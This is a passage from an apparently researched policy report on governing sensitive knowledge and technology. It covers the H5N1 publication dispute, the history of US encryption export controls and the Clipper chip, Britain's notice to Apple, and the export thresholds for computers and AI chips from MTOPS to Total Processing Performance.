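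The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent panel, to review both papers. In *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), Keim, the board's acting chair, told the Senate that the board had voted unanimously in November 2011 against full publication. By a split vote, it then recommended publishing the general findings without key details. The government agreed and passed the advice on, but NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) states that it was not binding. Officials promised to build a secure system for sharing the details with people who had a legitimate need.

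Both teams reluctantly accepted. Export rules normally exempt basic research as long as researchers share the results freely, so the teams lost the exemption by agreeing to limit access, as WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains. When the board met again in March 2012, foreign experts needed American and Dutch licences to read the revised papers, and had to return their printed copies afterwards.

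The sharing system was never set up. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* attributes this to the lack of any authority able and willing to decide who should receive the details, since the work and the journals crossed national borders. The only options left were to publish everything or nothing.

The board reversed itself at the March meeting. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's with some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that withholding the details would damage international cooperation on influenza. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be misused immediately, while its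 benefits would take longer.

The failure of limited sharing only partly explains the change. The board also had new information from the researchers, and a classified briefing led many members to think that full publication would not appreciably raise the risk of misuse. The US government had also just adopted a policy of reviewing such research from an early stage, so officials no longer had to wait until publication to intervene. Even so, Keim quoted a member's view that the board had "only kicked this can down the road".

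Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government. The American debate had surprised the government, which saw an export licence as its only tool, according to a presentation posted by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. In a letter published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), ministers told parliament that European rules required a licence to export detailed information on producing certain pathogens. Sending the paper to an American journal would be such an export. The government wanted to act before Fouchier submitted the revised version because, as Fouchier noted, *Science* would then have a constitutional right to publish it.

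Fouchier at first planned to submit his study without an export licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, and eventually applied for the licence under protest. On 27 April the responsible minister, Bleker (2012), announced in another *Vogelpestcrisis* letter that he had granted it, citing the American board's advice and the US government's decision to accept that advice.

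Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would therefore need permits too. An appeal court annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no case. It did not decide whether the work was basic research, which the European rules exempt. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the biosecurity specialist Koos van der Bruggen said most people assumed that researchers still needed a licence. Anyone who wanted to contest this would have to sue before applying for one.

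### When researchers will wait

The 1940 fission committee shows that researchers can agree to hold back results even when they do not expect the law to force them to. Their field was small, and they feared the same threat, as France was falling to Germany. The government took no part, and Szilard was bluffing when he hinted to Turner that there was an official effort.

The 1939 attempt to withhold results failed, even though only the Columbia and Paris groups were doing the crucial neutron experiment and both feared Hitler. The French did not trust every other laboratory to keep quiet, and a single laboratory could ruin the plan by publishing. In his later effort, Breit had the editors' cooperation, so an author who waited was less likely to see a rival publish first in an American journal. He also offered authors eventual credit.

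Cryptographers had less reason to share the NSA's fears, since better codes would also protect businesses from fraud. Many cooperated anyway, perhaps because the agency objected to so few papers. Secrecy orders and export law may also have made them prefer voluntary review. But voluntary review was never tested on the kind of breakthrough that most worried the NSA.

Only two teams held the H5N1 results, but health officials and flu researchers in many countries had a claim to see them. Legal compulsion did not help keep the details private, because export law obstructed sharing them with a limited group and the Dutch licence only delayed publication. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that information is far harder to govern than physical goods. Accordingly, some later biosecurity measures target a physical step by screening orders for synthetic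 genes. Both the majority and the minority of the H5N1 board still wanted a secure way to give sensitive findings to the people who needed them.

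## Export licences and government access for encryption

By the 1990s the NSA's main worry about civilian cryptography had shifted from research papers to commercial software. Companies were putting encryption into products that anyone could buy, and the voluntary review of papers did not cover them. The US government used export licences to keep products with strong encryption from foreign buyers. It also tried to persuade companies to sell encryption that officials could unlock.

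### Key length

Encryption scrambles a readable message using a procedure, called a cipher, and a key, which is a string of 1s and 0s. Anyone with the right key can unscramble the message. Someone without it can look for a flaw in the cipher or try every possible key until the result makes sense. The second method, called a brute-force search, always works eventually, so the length of the key sets the maximum amount of work an eavesdropper needs to do to read a message.

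Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys (2 to the power of 40) and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. The table gives the time needed to try every key at 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of a machine that a civil liberties group built in 1998.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all of them | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
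| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | Software that was easy to export in the 1990s |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days | DES, the US federal standard from 1977 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 430,000 years | The Clipper chip |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | PGP, and web browsers sold inside the US |

On average, a search finds the key after trying about half the possible keys. The figures apply to ciphers in which both parties share one secret key. Public-key ciphers such as RSA need much longer keys, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts that are far quicker than trying every key. A 512-bit RSA key was already weak by the end of the 1990s.

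### How the licences worked

American law did not limit the encryption that people could use at home, but exporting strong encryption required an arms licence because the State Department kept it on the US Munitions List. The NSA advised on whether to grant these licences. In a declaration quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official said that the spread of such products would "make it easier for foreign intelligence targets" to keep information from the United States. The aim was therefore to make secrecy harder for foreigners, not to prevent it entirely.

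In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed on a fast export route for mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Banks could often get permission to use DES, with its 56-bit keys, in their foreign branches. Other products with longer keys generally could not be exported unless, as Vermeer notes, they included key escrow, in which someone keeps a copy of the key for authorised requests.

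Companies could make two versions of a product, as Netscape did when it sold a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else. But two versions cost more to maintain, and customers with offices in several countries wanted a single version that worked everywhere. Some firms sold the weak version at home too, and Vermeer counts slower adoption of encryption inside the United States among the policy's effects. The export rules therefore partly weakened domestic encryption, which Congress had never voted to do.

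In 1996, Lotus adopted an unusual compromise for the international edition of its office program Notes. The program used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of those bits with each message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. This left the NSA with 40 bits to search, while any other eavesdropper had to search all 64.

The Commerce Department took over licensing for civilian encryption at the end of 1996. Its rules normally let a company export software without a licence if the software was already public, came from basic research or was available from foreign suppliers, but none of these exemptions applied to encryption. Officials did not have to consider foreign availability, even though it was the most obvious reason for the controls to fail.

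Posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the person posting it took precautions to keep foreigners from accessing it. Officials judged each licence application on whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline. The applicant could not appeal to a court.

### Breaking the permitted keys

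Amateurs and academics set out to show how little protection the permitted keys gave, mainly by entering contests run by RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption and wanted to export stronger versions of it.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few larger computers in France | 8 days | About $10,000 of computing, by Netscape's estimate |
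| January 1997 | 40-bit | About 250 workstations at Berkeley | 3.5 hours | Idle university machines |
| June 1997 | 56-bit | Thousands of volunteers' computers | Several months | Donated computer time |
| February 1998 | 56-bit | Tens of thousands of volunteers' computers | 39 days | Donated computer time |
| July 1998 | 56-bit | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | Under $250,000 |
| January 1999 | 56-bit | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes | Donated computer time, plus the existing machine |

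The 1998 machine did the most to discredit the official position. The Electronic Frontier Foundation built it to rebut American officials who had said that governments could not read DES messages, or would need months and a multimillion-dollar network of computers to read one. The group needed less than a year and connected an ordinary PC to a large array of custom chips. According to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, more than 37,000 search units were running when the machine found the key, and most of the budget had gone on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have been cheaper.

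EFF put the machine's speed at more than 88 billion keys a second, and its designers put it at more than 92 billion. At either rate, it could try only about a quarter of the possible keys in 56 hours, so the group had some luck. A full search would have taken about nine days, which would still not deter an intelligence agency. In the January 1999 contest, EFF and the volunteer network Distributed.Net were testing 245 billion keys a second when they found the answer (EFF 1999).

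Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, pointed out that a single machine mattered more than the earlier networks because someone could run it in a private room and read real secret messages undetected. That was impossible with an internet project, since nobody can hide one with thousands of participants. EFF published the machine's complete design as a printed book, because putting it on the internet might have been a crime under the export rules.

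### The PGP investigation

In June 1991, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program he had written called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). He was worried about a Senate bill that urged makers of communications equipment to let the government read messages, and he wanted people to have strong encryption before any such law passed. Friends posted the program on computer networks, and copies soon reached other countries. From 1992, PGP used 128-bit keys.

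Zimmermann had not applied for a licence and had not personally sent the program abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether publishing software on an open network amounted to exporting arms. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996 without charging anyone or explaining why, so no court ruled on the question.

The investigation could not take PGP out of circulation, and it made the program famous, much as secrecy orders had drawn attention to some of the inventions they covered. It left Zimmermann in legal uncertainty for years and may have discouraged other programmers. One of them, the law professor Peter Junger, told the court in the Bernstein case that the export rules had led to self-censorship.

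PGP's supporters also found a legal way to export it. The rules covered software on floppy disks but not printed matter, so the supporters published the source code, the human-readable version of a program, as books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of a newer version and corrected the scanning errors, which took more than a thousand hours. The government had reserved the right to restrict print that a machine could easily scan, but never used it to stop the books. The licence system could therefore add some work for foreigners but could not keep the program from them.

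### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. He had described it in an academic paper and two short computer programs, and later wrote instructions in English that essentially translated the programs. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it in any of these forms. After long, fruitless correspondence, Bernstein sued in February 1995. The department then said that the paper had never needed a licence, but that the programs and instructions did.

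The main legal dispute was over whether source code is speech. The government saw a program as a device for encrypting messages, whatever else it might be. Bernstein's lawyers argued that programmers write source code for each other to read, so a licence requirement was censorship in advance. Judge Marilyn Patel agreed in April 1996 that source code was protected speech, and that December she held that the arms export rules were unconstitutional as applied to it. The government had by then moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules, and Patel struck those down in August 1997. That ruling did not take effect while the government appealed.

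On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that source code can express an idea or method to human readers, and that a computer cannot use it until another program has translated it. They accepted that the government may regulate some uses of code. But the export rules required permission before publication, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and offered no review by a judge. The majority thought that this much power would lead people to censor themselves, even if officials never abused it.

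According to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the panel had also held that the courts could not separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products. If the ruling had stood, it might have ended many of the export controls on encryption. The government asked for a rehearing in June, and on 30 September the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) granted one before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion.

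The rehearing never took place. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and in April the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein objected to the new rules too, but Patel ruled in July 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge them, according to the Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That ruling ended the claim against the Commerce Department. Patel dismissed the claim against the State Department in October, after a government lawyer promised that officials would not enforce some of the rules against researchers. In a passage quoted on Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, Patel wrote that Bernstein could return if there was ever a "concrete threat of enforcement".

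The appeals court's statement that source code is protected speech is therefore not binding law. Patel's early rulings do not bind other courts, and the government won the final judgment. Junger points out in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that his own lawsuit, *Junger v. Daley*, is the stronger precedent. In that case, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not decide whether the export controls were constitutional, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

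Bernstein got much of what he sued for, because researchers could publish encryption code with far less trouble after 2000. As with the secrecy orders of the 1970s, officials made concessions before a final ruling could define the limits of their power.

### The Clipper chip

Export controls did not restrict encryption inside the United States, where the FBI feared it would make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a telephone chip that would encrypt calls well but leave police a way to decrypt them. The NSA designed the chip's 80-bit cipher and kept it secret.

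It worked as follows:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and its own permanent device key. Two government agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury, each held one part of that key. Neither part was of any use alone.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation.
3. Each chip also sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the temporary key, encrypted with the device key, together with the chip's serial number. A further key, common to the whole family of chips, protected the block.
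4. Police who had legal authority for a wiretap used the family key to read the serial number. They took it to the two agencies, which released their parts of the device key.
5. With the complete device key, police could recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

Splitting the device key prevented a corrupt official at one agency from eavesdropping alone. But once police had both parts, they could decrypt any call made with that telephone, including earlier calls they had recorded.

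The administration hoped to create a market for Clipper by buying the chips itself, and did not ask Congress to make them compulsory. AT&T had planned to sell a telephone encryption device that used DES, but the government persuaded it to use Clipper instead, with an order for about 9,000 units. A federal standard followed in February 1994. Officials expected that large purchases would lower the price, and that firms dealing with the government would want compatible equipment. They also offered easier export for Clipper products.

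Few private customers had a reason to want the Clipper chip. A business that feared foreign spies could buy encryption to which the government held no key, and a foreign customer would be giving the American government access to its calls. Outside experts could not fully examine the chip's cipher because it was secret. Almost all of the roughly 300 public comments on the proposed standard were hostile. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could defeat the data field that gave the government access while still using the chip's encryption.

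AT&T sold somewhere between 10,000 and 17,000 Clipper devices, and the government's initial order made up a large share of them. The government had persuaded AT&T, but it also needed millions of private buyers, and it was a small customer in the market for telephones and software. Clipper required a special chip just as encryption was moving into software, which people could copy and change for free.

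### From munition to ordinary product

At Congress's request, a National Research Council committee studied the whole policy. The central conclusion of its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, was that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Most of the committee's members had security clearances and had heard the intelligence agencies' classified case, but the committee concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without secret information. This weakened a standard official argument that critics would change their minds if they knew what the agencies knew.

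The committee recommended relaxing the controls in stages rather than abolishing them. The first step would be to allow easy export of products that used 56-bit DES. The committee also thought the government should try key escrow for its own purposes before promoting it to everyone else.

The administration only partly relaxed the export controls. When it moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, it allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a successor to key escrow in which approved private firms could hold the keys. In July 1998, a machine built by EFF, a small charity, took only days to break DES, a 56-bit cipher that companies were by then getting permission to export. In September 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

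In September 1999, while still contesting the Bernstein ruling, the US government announced that it would lift most of its remaining controls on encryption exports. Under the new rule, which took effect on 14 January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any key length to most customers abroad after a single technical review. People who published source code openly had only to notify the government. Sales to countries under American sanctions stayed restricted.

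Several pressures pushed the government to relax the controls in those years, though nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Software companies were lobbying hard and had support in Congress for bills that would have forced a change. The court cases threatened to end the controls on terms the government did not choose. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, so the government also had an economic reason to relent. Some supervision remained. LWN, a news site for Linux programmers, described the new system as one in which researchers sent encryption items to the Commerce Department for approval instead of getting a licence for every viewer.

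### Whether the controls bought time

The best argument for the controls is that they weakened default encryption, and most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. For most of the 1990s, foreign buyers of American browsers and office programs got 40-bit keys unless they looked for something better. Intelligence agencies collect a great deal from people who take no special precautions, so weak defaults may have been valuable even though PGP was free. Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption.

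On this view, the NSA needed only a delay. It had time to adapt its methods, and it learned about companies' products from the licence reviews. But any evidence that the controls helped intelligence work is probably still secret, so they are hard to judge, like secrecy orders.

Export controls on encryption arguably failed because they didn't stop the people who most concerned the security agencies. Vermeer concludes that these people, like other motivated users, could still get strong encryption. A survey cited by EFF found DES in 281 foreign products by December 1997, compared with 466 American ones. A hostile government or a careful criminal could buy one of the foreign products or download PGP.

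James Lewis argues in a piece for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, that the controls also damaged American industry. He says foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the restrictions ended, and that some advertised their products as free of American arms export rules. By his account, American firms then recovered and came to dominate internet software and services. Lewis gives no sales figures, and American firms had many other advantages, so their later success is weak evidence about the effect of the controls. Vermeer is more cautious and finds "some evidence" of significant economic harm.

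These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different users. The controls probably kept strong encryption from many foreigners who had no particular interest in it, but they failed to keep it from determined adversaries. How far the controls succeeded overall depends on how much useful intelligence came from the less interested users.

The government also lost public trust. Vermeer describes lasting animosity towards it, and especially towards the NSA, after officials pressed on without the agreement of companies and researchers. The agency had won some of that agreement in the early 1980s through its review of cryptography papers. After the export controls ended, the government looked for other ways to read encrypted messages, including by trying to insert hidden weaknesses into cryptographic standards.

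### The weak modes that stayed behind

The export rules left a weakness in web security that hardly anyone noticed for 15 years. In the 1990s, engineers designed the protocols for secure web connections to include "export-grade" options, so that an American website could communicate with a foreign customer's browser that had only weak encryption. When the rules changed, browsers and websites gained strong encryption, but many kept the old options for compatibility.

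In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could make them use a 512-bit RSA key, the old export limit, even when both supported much stronger keys. The researchers could break such a key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. About a third of secure websites still accepted these keys. Logjam, which another group disclosed that May, exploited leftover support for export-strength keys in Diffie-Hellman key exchange. It affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. Companies then removed the weak options from browsers and servers.

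Many of the people at risk were Americans using software that their own government had never meant to weaken. Such options also survived outside the web. Vermeer links export-grade encryption to weaknesses that researchers revealed in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries. One of its ciphers nominally had an 80-bit key but reduced it to 32 bits. A machine as fast as the 1998 one could try every 32-bit key in about a twentieth of a second.

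The officials who set the 40-bit limit could hardly have accounted for how hard it would be to remove the weak option after the export rule ended. A government can end such a rule with one announcement, but removing the option from equipment around the world depends on thousands of organisations that may not know they have it.

### Britain's orders to Apple

Governments have continued to ask for built-in access. The most important current dispute is between the British government and Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple encrypts customers' backups and photos but holds the keys in its data centres, so it can hand over readable data when it receives a warrant. When Advanced Data Protection is on, the keys for most kinds of data exist only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if it receives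 a warrant.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the British government to serve a "technical capability notice", a secret order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In January 2025 the Home Office served one on Apple. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the notice covered users anywhere in the world and required Apple to remove its encryption where this was "reasonably practicable". The law barred Apple from discussing the notice, but the *Washington Post* revealed its existence in February.

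Later that month, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain, which left their data under the standard setting, for which Apple already held the keys. It did not build a new way into the protected accounts. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) suggests that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature from new users, though the notice's terms are still secret. Apple maintains that it has never built a master key to any of its products and never will.

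Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases, and the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty brought their own claim. American officials objected to a foreign government seeking access to Americans' data. In August 2025, before the tribunal had decided the case, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

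Britain had instead narrowed its order to Apple. In September 2025 the Home Office issued a second one, which press reports described as limited to British users. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* notes that nobody outside the case knows whether "British" refers to citizens, residents or anyone in the country. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim that October because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

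The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed, arguing that doing so would damage national security. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) rejected that argument and confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the order. The government had also let Apple discuss it with senior American officials. The judges saw no harm in confirming what "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, but they accepted that publishing all the details would be damaging.

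The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, two of which the tribunal can hear entirely in public. The first of these is whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and the second is whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If Apple loses on the second, companies may be unable to offer British customers a service in which only the customer holds the keys.

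Meanwhile, the position of British users has hardly changed. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that, as of 21 November 2026, new users in Britain still could not switch on Advanced Data Protection, while people in other countries could. British users who already had it kept it. Apple cannot switch it off for them because it does not have their keys. According to a support page quoted in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026), they will have to switch it off themselves to keep using their accounts. Apple had not set a deadline for this.

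The British approach avoids one of Clipper's main weaknesses. The government can give a legal order to a company that already has millions of customers, so it does not have to hold keys or create a market for a special product. A government spokesperson compared the power to a judge's authority to allow a search of a home or parcel, and said that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions.

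Critics reply that if Apple can read an account, a hacker who breaks into Apple's systems may be able to read it too. They also expect serious criminals to move to other services, but technical officials at GCHQ argued in a 2018 essay that criminals would not simply switch when they learned that a service allowed access. There is some evidence for both views from the 1990s, when many people kept the weak encryption that came with their software while others sought out PGP.

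## Export thresholds for computers and AI chips

The US government used key length to decide which encryption products needed an export licence, and speed to decide which computers did. Exporters needed a licence for any computer whose performance exceeded a set threshold. A seller can work out a machine's performance figure from its data sheet, and an official can check it. But computers get faster every year, so a fixed threshold soon covers machines that ordinary offices buy.

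### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The unit in the 1990s was MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. It described the peak speed a design allowed, which real programs seldom reach. The threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 190,000 in 2002, so it doubled about once a year. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, give the history:

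| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | To cover the few supercomputers of the time |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Faster machines with more uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | A study found lower levels too hard to control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Wide availability, including from foreign makers |
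| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both | The same |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard left, but a statute required controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors reached this level |

From 1996, officials sorted countries into four tiers, mainly by the risk that a computer sold there would end up in a weapons programme. Exports to close allies needed no licence, while applications to export to countries such as Cuba and North Korea were likely to be refused. The table's later figures are for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

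Some computers reached weapons laboratories anyway. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM machines for the site where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, which sent it back that November. The House Select Committee judged in *High Performance Computers*, part of its 1999 report, that China had been using such machines for nuclear weapons work.

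Congress had already tightened the rules in a defence act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and four departments had ten days to object. The president could raise this threshold only after reporting to Congress and waiting six months, while the technology kept improving. The act also required officials to inspect the computers after delivery. By January 2002 they were about 700 inspections behind, partly because they still had to inspect machines too old to need control.

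### The Goodman test

The study behind the 1996 change was *Building on the Basics* (1995), by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. It offered a way to tell whether any threshold could work, using two performance levels:

- The lower bound is the level below which control is no longer practical, because the machines are too common or too easy to get elsewhere.
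- The upper bound is the least performance that important military uses need.

An export threshold makes sense only between the lowest limit officials can enforce and the performance level a military use requires. If the first rises above the second, no limit that officials can enforce will keep that use from an adversary.

The upper bound also depends on whether any hostile country has the skill to pursue the use in question, according to a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. Simulating a nuclear explosion, for example, takes data from real tests, which few countries have. A fast computer is much more useful to a country that has tested bombs, because that country can use it to improve them with fewer tests and less chance of detection.

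GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 review by Congress's audit agency, gives figures for applying the test to the January 1996 policy. Controlling exports of computers that performed below about 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) was impractical. One group of national security uses needed about 7,000 MTOPS, and another needed 10,000 or more.

For the first group, the two bounds coincided, which left no room for a threshold. For the second group, the bounds allowed any limit between 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, so the government's limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers was just high enough. By July 1999 the civilian limit was 12,300, so civilian buyers in China could buy without a licence a machine fast enough for some uses in the second group. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

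Clusters pushed the lower bound up faster than single machines alone would have. A cluster is a set of ordinary computers that share a task over a network. A buyer could order several machines, each below the threshold, and link them after delivery. Clusters are less suited to problems in which processors must constantly exchange data, because the processors lose time waiting for the network. But clusters made it much harder to find an important use that was still out of reach. According to the follow-up study, controls on the hardware were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

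In practice, officials paid attention mainly to the lower bound. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that GAO twice examined the president's justifications for raising the threshold. It found that the administration had based its decisions on which computers were widely available, without clearly stating which security interests it was protecting at each level. The threshold therefore rose as more powerful computers became widely available. Some military work had long been possible on computers below the threshold. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

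Supporters replied that an imperfect measure was better than none, and that officials could adjust it as computers improved. The direct cost to industry looks small by 2004. In that fiscal year, licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China totalled about $35 million. That figure excludes sales lost to customers who bought elsewhere to avoid the paperwork, and by then few computers were fast enough to need a licence.

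### Adjusted Peak Performance

By 2005 experts agreed that the MTOPS formula ranked computers wrongly. It overrated machines built from ordinary processors, and sometimes a seller needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to calculate it. The United States and Japan proposed a replacement to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of exporting countries, which accepted it unanimously. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in April 2006:

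APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Each R is one processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications, in trillions per second. Scientific simulations use this high-precision arithmetic. W is a weighting factor, 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops.

BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates the adjusted peak performance (APP) of a server with four AMD Opteron processors. Each processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and does two operations per cycle, which makes 0.0052 trillion operations a second. Multiplying that by the formula's weighting of 0.3 gives 0.00156 per processor. The server's APP is therefore 0.00624, well below the licensing limit of 0.75 at the time.

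A cluster of 1,024 of these servers also has an APP of 0.00624 because, under the rule, exporters do not add up processors joined by an ordinary network. The Cray XT3, a supercomputer with 4,096 processors of the same speed on a specially designed network, has an APP of 6.39. Both systems have the same peak arithmetic speed, but the Cray's APP is about a thousand times higher. BIS had in effect stopped trying to control ordinary clusters, but it kept control of the few machines that only specialist firms could build.

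Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is still in use, and AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server processors. But APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic, while AI models mostly run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip designed purely for AI could score zero.

### Total Processing Performance

In October 2022 BIS introduced controls on AI chips for China, including a limit of 4,800 on what it later named Total Processing Performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones gets the same score for both, so its maker cannot lower the score by quoting the other format.

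The 2022 rule had a second condition. A chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This was an attempt to deal with clusters, since companies train large AI models on thousands of linked chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded by slowing the links on its chips for China:

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) |
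|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800, for China | 312 | 4,992 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 |
| H800, for China | 989 | 15,824 | 400 |
| H20, for China | 148 | 2,368 | 900 |

The A800 and H800 kept the full arithmetic speed of the chips they replaced, so Chinese companies could legally buy almost the same computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

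BIS removed the link-speed condition in October 2023, so a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. This covered the A800 and H800. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, BIS also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. A further category, with lighter conditions, began at a TPP of 2,400. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes BIS's aim as limiting advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance without unduly interfering with trade.

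Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP was 32 points below 2,400 and whose density was about 2.9. It had less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but more and faster memory, which matters a great deal for inference (running a model after training). IFP, a Washington think tank that wanted the H20 blocked, said it outperformed the banned H100 by 20 per cent on such tasks. TPP did not measure the memory performance that mattered for a growing share of AI work, much as MTOPS had not accounted for clusters of computers. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory sold as separate parts.

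Companies could design chips that stayed just within the export limit because the US Bureau of Industry and Security published the limit in advance, and because adapting a new chip takes less time than amending a rule. A secret limit would have been harder to exploit, but exporters could not have known when they were breaking it.

### Permitted sales and smuggling in late 2026

An exporter needs a licence for a chip with a TPP above the limit, and the government can grant one. In April 2025 the government also required licences for the H20, then agreed in July to issue them. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, which has a TPP more than three times the limit. The H200 uses the same processor design as the H100 but has more memory.

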